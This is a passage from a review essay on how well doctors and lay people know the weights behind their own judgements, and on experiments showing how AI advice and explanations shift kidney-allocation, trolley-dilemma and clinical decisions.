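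Doctors mostly erred by saying that a feature mattered when they had not used it. When they said that a feature made no difference, they were usually right.

Some of the weights reflected moral views. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some of the first group thought treatment would be wasted on a smorker, and some wanted to withhold it until the patient stopped smoking. Others asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. The doctors who were less likely to prescribe to smokers also tended to be less likely to prescribe to overweight patients. Many of the doctors knew their policy on smokers and could defend it, so knowing their own weights better would not have removed the disagreement.

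Evans and colleagues think that the doctors knew which risk factors were medically relevant but could not combine so many of them intuitively. A later paper, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), suggests why they didn't notice this. It recorded which pieces of information 30 GPs chose to look at while making prescribing judgements. Their choices resembled their own ratings of how much each piece influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their judgements. A doctor may read the family history, remember reading it, and conclude that it affected the decision.

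Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, tested two charitable explanations for the mismatch and rejected both. One was that the doctors knew their weights but could not express them, and the other was that the weighted-sum model created the mismatch.

Hospital specialists had similar trouble. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues asked 89 British and Australian rheumatologists how much importance they attached to different signs of rheumatoid arthritis (*Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, 1986). The stated policies accounted for only 39% of the variation in the same doctors' judgements of patients described on paper. In an earlier study by the same group, *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II* (1983), three clinical variables explained over 94% of the variation in two rheumatologists' judgements,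 but the models fitted to those judgements differed markedly from how the doctors believed they made them.

All these doctors assessed one patient at a time, and treating one patient did not deprive another of treatment. Transplant clinicians might know the weights behind their own judgements better, since they have to justify their decisions to colleagues, or less well, since a listing decision involves more considerations.

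### Evidence that people know more

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that older studies underestimated people's self-knowledge. Many earlier researchers assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, but people often take shortcuts, such as basing a choice on a single feature. In the experiments, members of the US public made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine features. They then reported the weights and any shortcuts they had used. The researchers fitted several kinds of model to each person's choices and found that only 40% of participants had used the full weighted sum.

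Reported and fitted weights matched well. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes and 0.57 in one with films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when participants who relied on one feature were excluded. Other people also studied all of a participant's choices and guessed the weights. They were less accurate than the participants themselves, which suggests that people have some inside knowledge of how they choose.

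These results weaken the general claim that people don't know why they decide as they do, but they cast less doubt on the findings about GPs. If a doctor had taken a shortcut and looked only at cholesterol, the regression would have shown a large weight on cholesterol and almost none on other factors, and the doctor would still have been wrong to report using family history.

Choices among schools produced much lower figures. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose 14 times among three imaginary high schools that differed on features such as graduation rate. They then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly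 reached only 0.79, so the method could not have produced a perfect score. In 16% to 21% of decisions, the stated weights predicted a different choice from the inferred ones.

The two research teams measured different kinds of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues compared the nine features within each person, so participants did well if they knew which features mattered most to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people with each other on one feature at a time, so parents needed to know whether they cared about graduation rates more than other parents did. A committee that compares itself with an allocation score needs this second, apparently harder, kind of knowledge, because it has to notice that it gives urgency more weight than the formula does.

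Lay people choosing between kidney patients also overstated how many features they took into account. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had participants make such choices over five sessions. Those who finished all five then scored the influence of eight features, including years of life gained, waiting time and past crimes. These scores differed most from the fitted weights among the people whose choices were most consistent, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. The likely reason is that these people relied on very few features but reported that more had mattered, much as the GPs did.

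### Showing people their own weights

A committee that doesn't know its own weights can't reliably tell how they differ from a system's. It can learn them through cognitive feedback, in which researchers show people the weights fitted to their own judgements, often next to the weights that best predict the correct answer.

*Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* (1990) describes training 11 experienced doctors at student health services to predict which patients with a sore throat would have a positive throat culture, a laboratory test for bacteria. The doctors attended a one-hour lecture, did three sessions with computer-based cognitive feedback, and received monthly reports on the percentage of cultures that came back positive. Their predictions for simulated patients improved.

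It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Doctors who had been overestimating the likelihood of infection could have improved just by learning from the monthly reports how common it was. The study combined three methods and included 11 doctors, so it is better evidence for the whole course than for any part of it.

The task also has a right answer, so a program can compare a doctor's weights with those that predict positive cultures, and the doctor can move towards the predictive weights. But how much urgency should count against benefit in allocation is a value judgement, so feedback can only show people where the weights they use differ from the weights they think they use.

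Knowing about such a mismatch could still be useful. A GP who thinks family history should count, but learns that it had no effect on 130 decisions, can start using it or stop saying that they use it. A selection committee could find the same mismatch in how it treats family support. But better predictions of throat culture results are not evidence that people revise their values when they see such a mismatch, or that they do so for good reasons.

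### Whether there are stable weights to find

Cognitive feedback also assumes that a person has a set of weights to report. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. The participants imagined they were on a hospital committee designing new allocation rules. They said which patient features should count and then talked through three choices, each between two patients.

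Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't work like a fixed weight. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that a child's loss of a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, since the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Two thought children mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

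A regression would misdescribe the people with a five-year threshold. It would give every year of waiting the same moderate weight, although these people see no difference between one year and four and a big difference between four and six. If they saw that weight, they could fairly deny that it reflects how they judge.

Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later treated it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. The interviewers offered five descriptions of how people decide, and many participants said the closest to their own method was assigning weights to features and adding them up. When asked about the weights, they could say which features counted for more but couldn't give precise numbers.

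*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people reverse a decision, which interviews can't show, by giving them the same cases repeatedly. Lay participants chose between two kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

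In one of the hard pairs in the second study, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and one who would gain 20. The first patient had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependant, while the second was obese but would be able to work more. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. On average, each participant gave their own more common answer in 86% of repetitions. On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, participants were at least 99% consistent. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

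Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On that hard pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average to give an answer that went against their usual choice, compared with 9.1 seconds for other answers. People also wavered more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. This link could be partly circular, because Boerstler and colleagues fitted the weights to all of a person's choices, including the inconsistent ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the team fitted the weights only to pairs that weren't repeated, and the link remained among 404 people. Those participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

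Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Part of the mismatch arises because each session includes few choices. When the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still matched on only 89% of pairs, which leaves a gap of about nine percentage points that the method alone doesn't explain.

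The gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with strangers is probably larger than these figures suggest. The researchers compared different people using models built from all of each person's sessions, and those models are less noisy than the ones built from single sessions. With equally noisy models, two strangers would probably agree less than 73% of the time.

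### What the inconsistency means

These results may mean that people have no settled weights for a system to reveal. They would then form a judgement when they meet a case, and might judge the same case differently a week later. A committee that studied a system's weights would be adopting those weights rather than discovering its own, much as a person might accept false feedback about their own values. Alternatively, people may have settled weights but apply them unevenly, in which case stating the weights could help them be consistent.

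In *Clinical judgement analysis*, Kirwan and colleagues report that some rheumatologists applied their own policies inconsistently, and so disagreed with colleagues whose policies were similar. These doctors could benefit from seeing their weights and checking each new judgement against them. People's near-perfect consistency on easy kidney pairs suggests that they don't invent their values each time.

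Other people seem to change how they weigh features. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated pairs, and how similar their fitted models were from one session to the next. The 153 people in the lower half on both measures kept changing the relative importance of the features. The 147 in the upper half on both came to rely more on their single most important feature. The researchers point out that this second change could come from tiredness or from people working out what they think. Researchers can't tell which from a record of choices, so they would also have to ask participants for their reasons.

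Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some people may be indifferent between two patients with similar scores, so their choices could vary while their values stayed the same. The choice still matters to the patients, though, and who gets a kidney should not depend on someone's mood that day. Visible weights could help a committee see when two patients are nearly tied. The members could then agree on a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the patient who has waited longer, and use it every time.

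Committees may be steadier than these participants, who were lay people with nothing at stake and often answered in under ten seconds. Still, the inconsistency is large compared with the precision some comparisons require. In the invented case of patients A and B, moving about one percentage point of weight from benefit to urgency was enough to reverse the ranking. People who reverse one hard choice in seven are unlikely to have a weight for urgency that is accurate to one percentage point, so a disagreement that small is weak evidence about their values.

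Larger discrepancies are more promising, especially considerations that people wrongly believe they use. To find them, a committee would need weights fitted to its own judgements as well as the system's weights. Past decisions would be a poor source, because real patients' features tend to be correlated and a committee may not have enough cases. The members could instead judge a large set of invented patients, as the Plymouth doctors did. They would have to judge the patients separately to find out whose weights the committee's decisions follow.

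## Experiments on AI advice about who should get a kidney

People who aren't sure how they weigh urgency against benefit could use an AI's stated weights to work out their own, or they could just adopt the AI's. In both cases their choices might move towards the advice, so it's hard to tell which happened from an experiment that records only choices. Some researchers have got closer to an answer by giving people random advice or advice without reasons.

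### Telling people what they value

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave people made-up feedback about their values. In the first of three studies, 91 US residents chose ten times between two patients who needed the same kidney. One patient had no dependent children and would live for 20 years after the transplant. The other had four and would live for between 1 and 19 years. Each participant then read that, according to "our AI model", they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants. There was no model, and the researchers assigned the messages at random. The participants then judged the same ten pairs in a new order, without being told that the pairs were repeats.

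Their choices barely changed. Chan and colleagues suspect that people had settled on a rule during the first ten choices, which would have been easy because only one number varied. Only 32 people got the message about life expectancy, so the study could also have missed a modest effect.

In the second study, with 322 people, participants received the feedback before making any choices. They first rated 14 statements about whether features such as race should count, none of which mentioned life expectancy or dependants. They then read that they cared more about one of these two features than the other, and some had to say immediately whether they agreed. The third study, with 369 people, attributed the feedback either to AI or to a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows the average share of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer.

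| Feedback | Study 2 | p | Study 3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | | 40% | |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 0.056 | 45% | 0.15 |
| Same message, then "do you agree?" | 56% | 0.057 | | |
| AI: you care more about dependants | 40% | 0.307 | 42% | 0.67 |
| Same message, then "do you agree?" | 49% | 0.85 | | |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | | | 60% | <0.001 |
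| Psychologists: you care more about dependants | | | 42% | 0.75 |

Each p-value is the probability of a difference from the control group at least as large as the one observed, in the predicted direction, if the feedback had no effect. The AI feedback did not produce a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 in any of the three studies. The AI message about life expectancy came close in the second study, with a gap of 11 percentage points. In the third, the gap was 5 points, no more than the difference between the two control groups. Only the psychologists' message about life expectancy clearly worked. Chan and colleagues think the word "expert" may explain this, although the same experts had no effect when they told people that they cared about dependants.

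Some participants had to say whether they agreed with the AI feedback. Among those told they cared more about dependants, the 46 who agreed went on to favour life expectancy in 34% of their choices, while the 21 who disagreed favoured it in 81%. Among those told they cared more about life expectancy, the figures were 69% for those who agreed and 19% for those who disagreed. Chan and colleagues had not planned this comparison and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

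People who already cared about dependants may have rejected the AI's claim that they cared more about life expectancy, and then chosen as they would have anyway. This is a simpler explanation than that disagreeing provoked them to prove the AI wrong. If so, nearly a third of the people in the dependants group recognised a poor description of their values before making any choices. They did better than the studies of doctors' stated weights would suggest, though they only had to know which of two features mattered more to them.

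The 11-point gap could be due to chance because participants varied so much. The paper reports a standard deviation of 10 points for the group that got the life expectancy message and the follow-up question. But the true figure must be roughly 20 points at least, because the same group combines people averaging 69% with people averaging 19%. With that much variation, the researchers would have needed far more participants to detect a shift of this size.

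"You care more about life expectancy than dependants" is a crude description of how someone weighs two factors. A surgeon would get a similar description from the model of his own judgement that Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed. The results suggest that a wrong description would mislead some surgeons, especially if the hospital presented it as the work of experts.

### An AI with similar or different values

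An AI system in a hospital would more likely recommend a patient than describe the doctor's values. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, randomly assigned people to decide kidney cases with no AI, with recommendations from an AI whose values resembled their own, or with recommendations from one whose values differed. The dissimilar AI changed more decisions overall. But when the AI and the person disagreed, people were more likely to defer to the AI whose recommendations reflected values like theirs, even if they didn't perceive it as similar.

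The two findings fit together because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a similar AI disagrees with someone 10 times and a dissimilar one 40 times. If the person gives way in 40% of disagreements with the first and 20% with the second, the similar AI changes four decisions and the dissimilar one changes eight. (These numbers are invented.)

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found the same pattern on questions with right answers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In experiments with 901 participants, they compared decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some failed on questions people usually find hard, others on questions people usually get right. Participants more readily followed advice they disagreed with when it came from the aids with human-like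 mistakes. The other aids improved participants' accuracy slightly more, and could have improved it much further if participants had followed the advice when the aid was right and they were wrong.

This is a problem for the idea that a committee learns from disagreement. An AI with unfamiliar weights would give the committee the most to think about, but its members would also be the most inclined to dismiss it. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, likewise found that people are readier to act on an AI's moral verdict when it fits what they already believe. People seem to filter advice through their existing values, which helps them reject strange recommendations but also leads them to reject useful corrections. For example, a committee that undervalues older patients would find an AI with the same bias more persuasive than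 one without it.

### Predictions that shift values

An AI can influence how people weigh patients without recommending anyone. *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which online workers chose between kidney patients who differed in waiting time, stage of disease, and whether they had once donated a kidney. Some workers also saw each patient's predicted chance of being alive five years after the transplant. Seeing the predictions changed how much weight workers gave the other facts, even when both patients had the same predicted chance.

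The workers were evidently not using a weighted sum, in which equal predictions would cancel out and leave the choice unchanged. In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the predictions either to AI or to a doctor. Workers relied more on the AI's predictions and gave the other facts less weight when they saw those predictions, possibly because they took the AI's figure as a summary of everything else about the patient. This difference between the AI and doctor conditions came mostly from workers under 40.

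Treating a prediction as a summary is partly sensible, because if the stage of disease affects survival, a good prediction already includes that effect and counting it again would be a mistake. But severe disease is also a reason to treat someone first, and a survival figure does not include that reason. A surgeon who sees a precise prediction of benefit might therefore give urgency less weight without deciding that it deserves less. Stated weights could help by showing urgency and benefit separately.

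### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Larger experiments on moral advice have used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the "switch" version, a person can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger in front of it.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then recruited 1,851 US residents. Each read one of six such answers, credited either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and then judged one version of the dilemma. The researchers analysed only the 767 people who could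 afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

The advice had a large effect. In the bridge version, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after receiving ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after receiving its argument against. With the moral advisor's arguments, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgements in the switch version.

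Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This could be nearly accurate. Opposing advice pushes two groups in opposite directions, so it can produce a 38-point gap between them by changing the minds of only about 19% of the people across both groups.

The better evidence comes from how participants thought they would have judged without advice. If they had known how the advice affected them, these answers would have been about the same whichever advice they had read. Instead, the answers differed by about as much as the actual judgements. The gap narrowed only for the moral advisor in the bridge version. Many people whose minds the advice had changed apparently didn't realise it, or were wrong about the direction of the change. Participants were a little more likely to think the advice had influenced others, though 67% thought that other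 participants would have judged the same without it.

Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made little difference, although people say they distrust such advisers. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found, across four studies with 2,604 participants, that people were more averse to AI moral advisers than to human ones. This aversion can fade. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas at first and in 47% after seeing how good it was. A committee member who says they are sceptical of AI may be no harder to influence.

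### Taking away the reasons

If people examine moral advice, the reasons given with it should matter. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up to the trolley experiment in which some participants saw ChatGPT's recommendation with its argument and others saw only the recommendation. The analysis covered 1,269 people, all of whom judged the bridge version. The table shows how many approved of pushing the stranger.

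| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for the sacrifice | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against it | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, for the sacrifice | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor, against it | 18% | 19% |

The argument made no statistically significant difference in any row. ChatGPT's advice appeared to have more influence without an argument, with a gap of 54 points compared with 43, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

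Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29), but they didn't follow it more often. Among people who followed the reasoned advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79), although the words were the same. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice to escape an unpleasant dilemma and justify it to themselves afterwards. On this account, someone who has followed a chatbot can't easily appeal to its moral authority, so they tell themselves that its advice made sense. Participants may also have expected little of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised.

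This is the most damaging result for the claim that explanations improve deliberation. However, the arguments were rather shallow, as the researchers had noted in their first paper. An argument for a recommendation also gives reasons for one side, whereas a set of weights can show that a lead is as narrow as B's over A in the invented case, which might make a committee more willing to choose A. Krügel and colleagues did not test whether such a display would encourage people to disagree with the recommendation.

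Other experiments suggest that people pay some attention to what the advice recommends. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) gave people advice, with some explanation, on nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. Advice to follow a moral rule against harming people made participants more likely to follow it, but utilitarian advice, which favours the best overall outcome, had little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the bridge experiments, in which most people approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice to do it. In another of Wolff's studies, where an AI and a human adviser disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, not by who gave it.

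Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that the influence of advice depends on what it recommends. In two studies totaling 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but it had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. Decisions based on negative emotions were also harder to shift. If people followed any advice to escape a difficult choice, they should not be this selective. Wolff nevertheless concludes that people mostly use moral advice to save effort. People could do this and still be selective if they quickly accept advice that sounds decent and give more thought to advice that doesn't.

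### Changing a decision already made

The evidence is mixed on whether a selection committee would be harder to influence if it formed its own view before looking at the system. Chan and colleagues' first study suggests it would, but two newer experiments do not. In Wolff's fourth study, people decided first, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They were much less likely to keep their original decision when the advice opposed it.

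Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 56 younger and 74 older adults judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley problem. Each participant then read a reasoned argument by ChatGPT against their decision. After reading it, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version.

Some participants might have changed their minds without ChatGPT's argument, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice to show how many. On one hard kidney pair in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants gave their less common answer 14% of the time, so two answers from the same person would differ in up to 24% of cases. The dilemmas are too different for an exact comparison, but the effect of ChatGPT's argument may be much smaller than 32% or 37%.

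The type of message probably explains why Chan and colleagues found no change. Their participants read a general statement about their values, which did not tell them that any particular choice was wrong. Tamura's and Wolff's participants received advice that directly opposed a decision they had just made. Stated weights fall in between, because they come with a recommendation that may contradict the committee, but the committee has to work out why.

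Tamura and colleagues also found that people who had been less confident, or had found the judgement harder, were more likely to change their minds, while general trust in AI and experience with language models made no difference. Ikeda similarly found that people who were more afraid of being wrong were more influenced by both AI and experts, regardless of how much they trusted AI. In the bridge version, older adults with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability reversed their judgements more often. Their reversals look more like deference than careful reconsideration, whereas giving way when unsure is often sensible.

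### When following advice is reasonable

Someone evenly torn between two patients who thinks an adviser is right in 70% of such cases should be 70% confident in the adviser's choice. Moving towards advice is therefore not in itself a failure of reasoning. The trolley participants each saw only one answer and could not know that ChatGPT had also argued the opposite. Chan and colleagues' later participants had just answered 14 questions about their views, so they could reasonably believe that a model had analysed their answers.

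But people can defer reasonably without deliberating. A committee that followed a good system might make more accurate decisions without learning anything about how it weighs the criteria itself. To find out whether people examine advice, researchers could attach either a good or a bad argument to the same recommendation. In a kidney case, they could show some people weights that produce the recommended ranking and others a calculation with an obvious mistake, such as counting one patient's waiting time twice. People who check the advice should reject it more often when the calculation contains the mistake.

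Most participants in these experiments were again lay people deciding alone about invented cases, and *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most research on moral advice from AI relies on a single laboratory encounter. Tamura and colleagues' results suggest that committee members would yield to AI advice less often if experience makes them more confident. But they would probably want advice most in the cases where they are least sure.

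A hospital's AI system would apply the same weights every time, so even a small shift in people's decisions towards those weights would repeatedly favour the same kinds of patient. These experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers gave advice on both sides, and its effects partly cancelled out across participants. People may not share the system's weights. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models' kidney choices differ systematically from human ones. The weights can also change without the hospital doing anything. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

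## Experiments on clinicians who are shown explanations

Unlike the kidney and trolley dilemmas, many medical tasks have a correct answer. Researchers have given clinicians AI advice on such tasks, where they can measure whether explanations make clinicians more accurate and whether clinicians notice the AI's mistakes. In most of these experiments, the AI's predictions helped a good deal and the explanations added little.

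### What explanations add to predictions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from medicine and other fields. On average, people who saw AI predictions with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in accuracy than people without AI. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who saw predictions without explanations, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.16. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations would be 0.9 points.

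The true average gain from explanations may be even lower, because studies with a high risk of bias reported 0.28, while those with a low risk reported 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations that show how much each input contributed, the type most like stated weights, had an average effect of 0.11.

Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers, which left out ranking tasks. The analysis also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them with the next one. A committee that studied last month's disagreements with a system would learn in roughly this way, so the small average effect doesn't rule out a benefit from such reviews.

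Results from medicine are mixed. Of 13 studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that they made it worse. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

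In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days when they could see a model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days when they could also see which parts of earlier images the model had matched to the new one, but this further drop could easily be due to chance. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by accepting every estimate.

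Individual clinicians reacted very differently. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Neither experience nor prior opinions about AI predicted who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out such a link.

### Radiologists who see step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who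 saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

However, GPT-4's advice was also better when it gave its reasoning: it was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where its diagnoses and explanations were either right in every form or wrong in every form. In those cases, accuracy was about 94% with reasoning and 90% with a bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no statistically significant effect. They point out that this comparison drops many of the cases where advice made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the reasoning still appeared to help.

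Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but their figures give this only limited support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis. The difference was larger when the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was flawed, with radiologists accepting the diagnosis 94.0% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 81.2% if they didn't. Most of the advantage over a bare diagnosis therefore seems to come from accepting more good advice, not from rejecting more bad advice.

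Radiologists did worse with the list of five diagnoses, giving the model's top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of other options.

### When explanations make people more compliant

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of AI output in two experiments. In the first, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, either first alone and then with AI advice or in the reverse order. The AI was always right about ten of the images. The table shows how much the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

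| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Same, with a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Same, with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points on the ten images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on the two it got wrong, for an average gain of 2.9 points. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would reduce overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. People in this experiment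 became more accurate by agreeing with the AI more, without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the skin condition in each photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Written explanations seemed to help less than predictions alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

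Their low starting accuracy is another possible reason, because someone who would have been wrong anyway cannot become less accurate by following bad advice. A comparison with medical students is better evidence that expertise protects doctors, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more. Surgeons judging kidney offers know their field much better than these doctors knew rare skin conditions, so they may resist bad medical predictions more. It's less clear that medical expertise would protect them from a bad value judgement.

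### A deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is systematically biased. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

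Clinicians shown a standard model's predictions with explanations were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without AI, a gain that combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations. A biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance.

Jabbour and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against explanations than a small average effect would be, because a systematic bias produces a repeated pattern that people could notice. But the explanations were images, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that the usual heat maps show where a model focused, not what it found there. A stated weight at least lets people see which consideration it applies to. A committee might miss a bias against older patients in a heat map and still notice a weight of −0.3 on age, but Jabbour and colleagues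 didn't test this.

### Prescribing without a correct answer

Some treatment decisions, like allocation decisions, have no agreed correct answer. For example, doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how far AI advice shifted doctors' prescriptions.

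In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed both treatments for 16 patients described on a computer. Depending on the patient, each doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The explanation showed only which patient measurements had most influenced the recommendation. The table compares the prescriptions doctors made with each kind of advice to those made for the same patients without advice.

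| Advice | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 83 seconds |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 seconds |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | 79 seconds |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice significantly changed prescriptions of both treatments, but the explanation made no substantial difference. The figures somewhat exaggerate the influence of advice because they count changes in either direction, so they include the small differences that would arise by chance between two groups of doctors even if the advice had no effect. The changes in the row for other doctors' doses were not statistically significant.

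Doctors took about as long with the explanation as without it, so they probably didn't examine it closely. Some said the measurements it highlighted made no physiological sense. On average, doctors rated its usefulness about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher followed the explained recommendations no more closely than the others. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that researchers can judge explanations by asking clinicians whether they find them useful.

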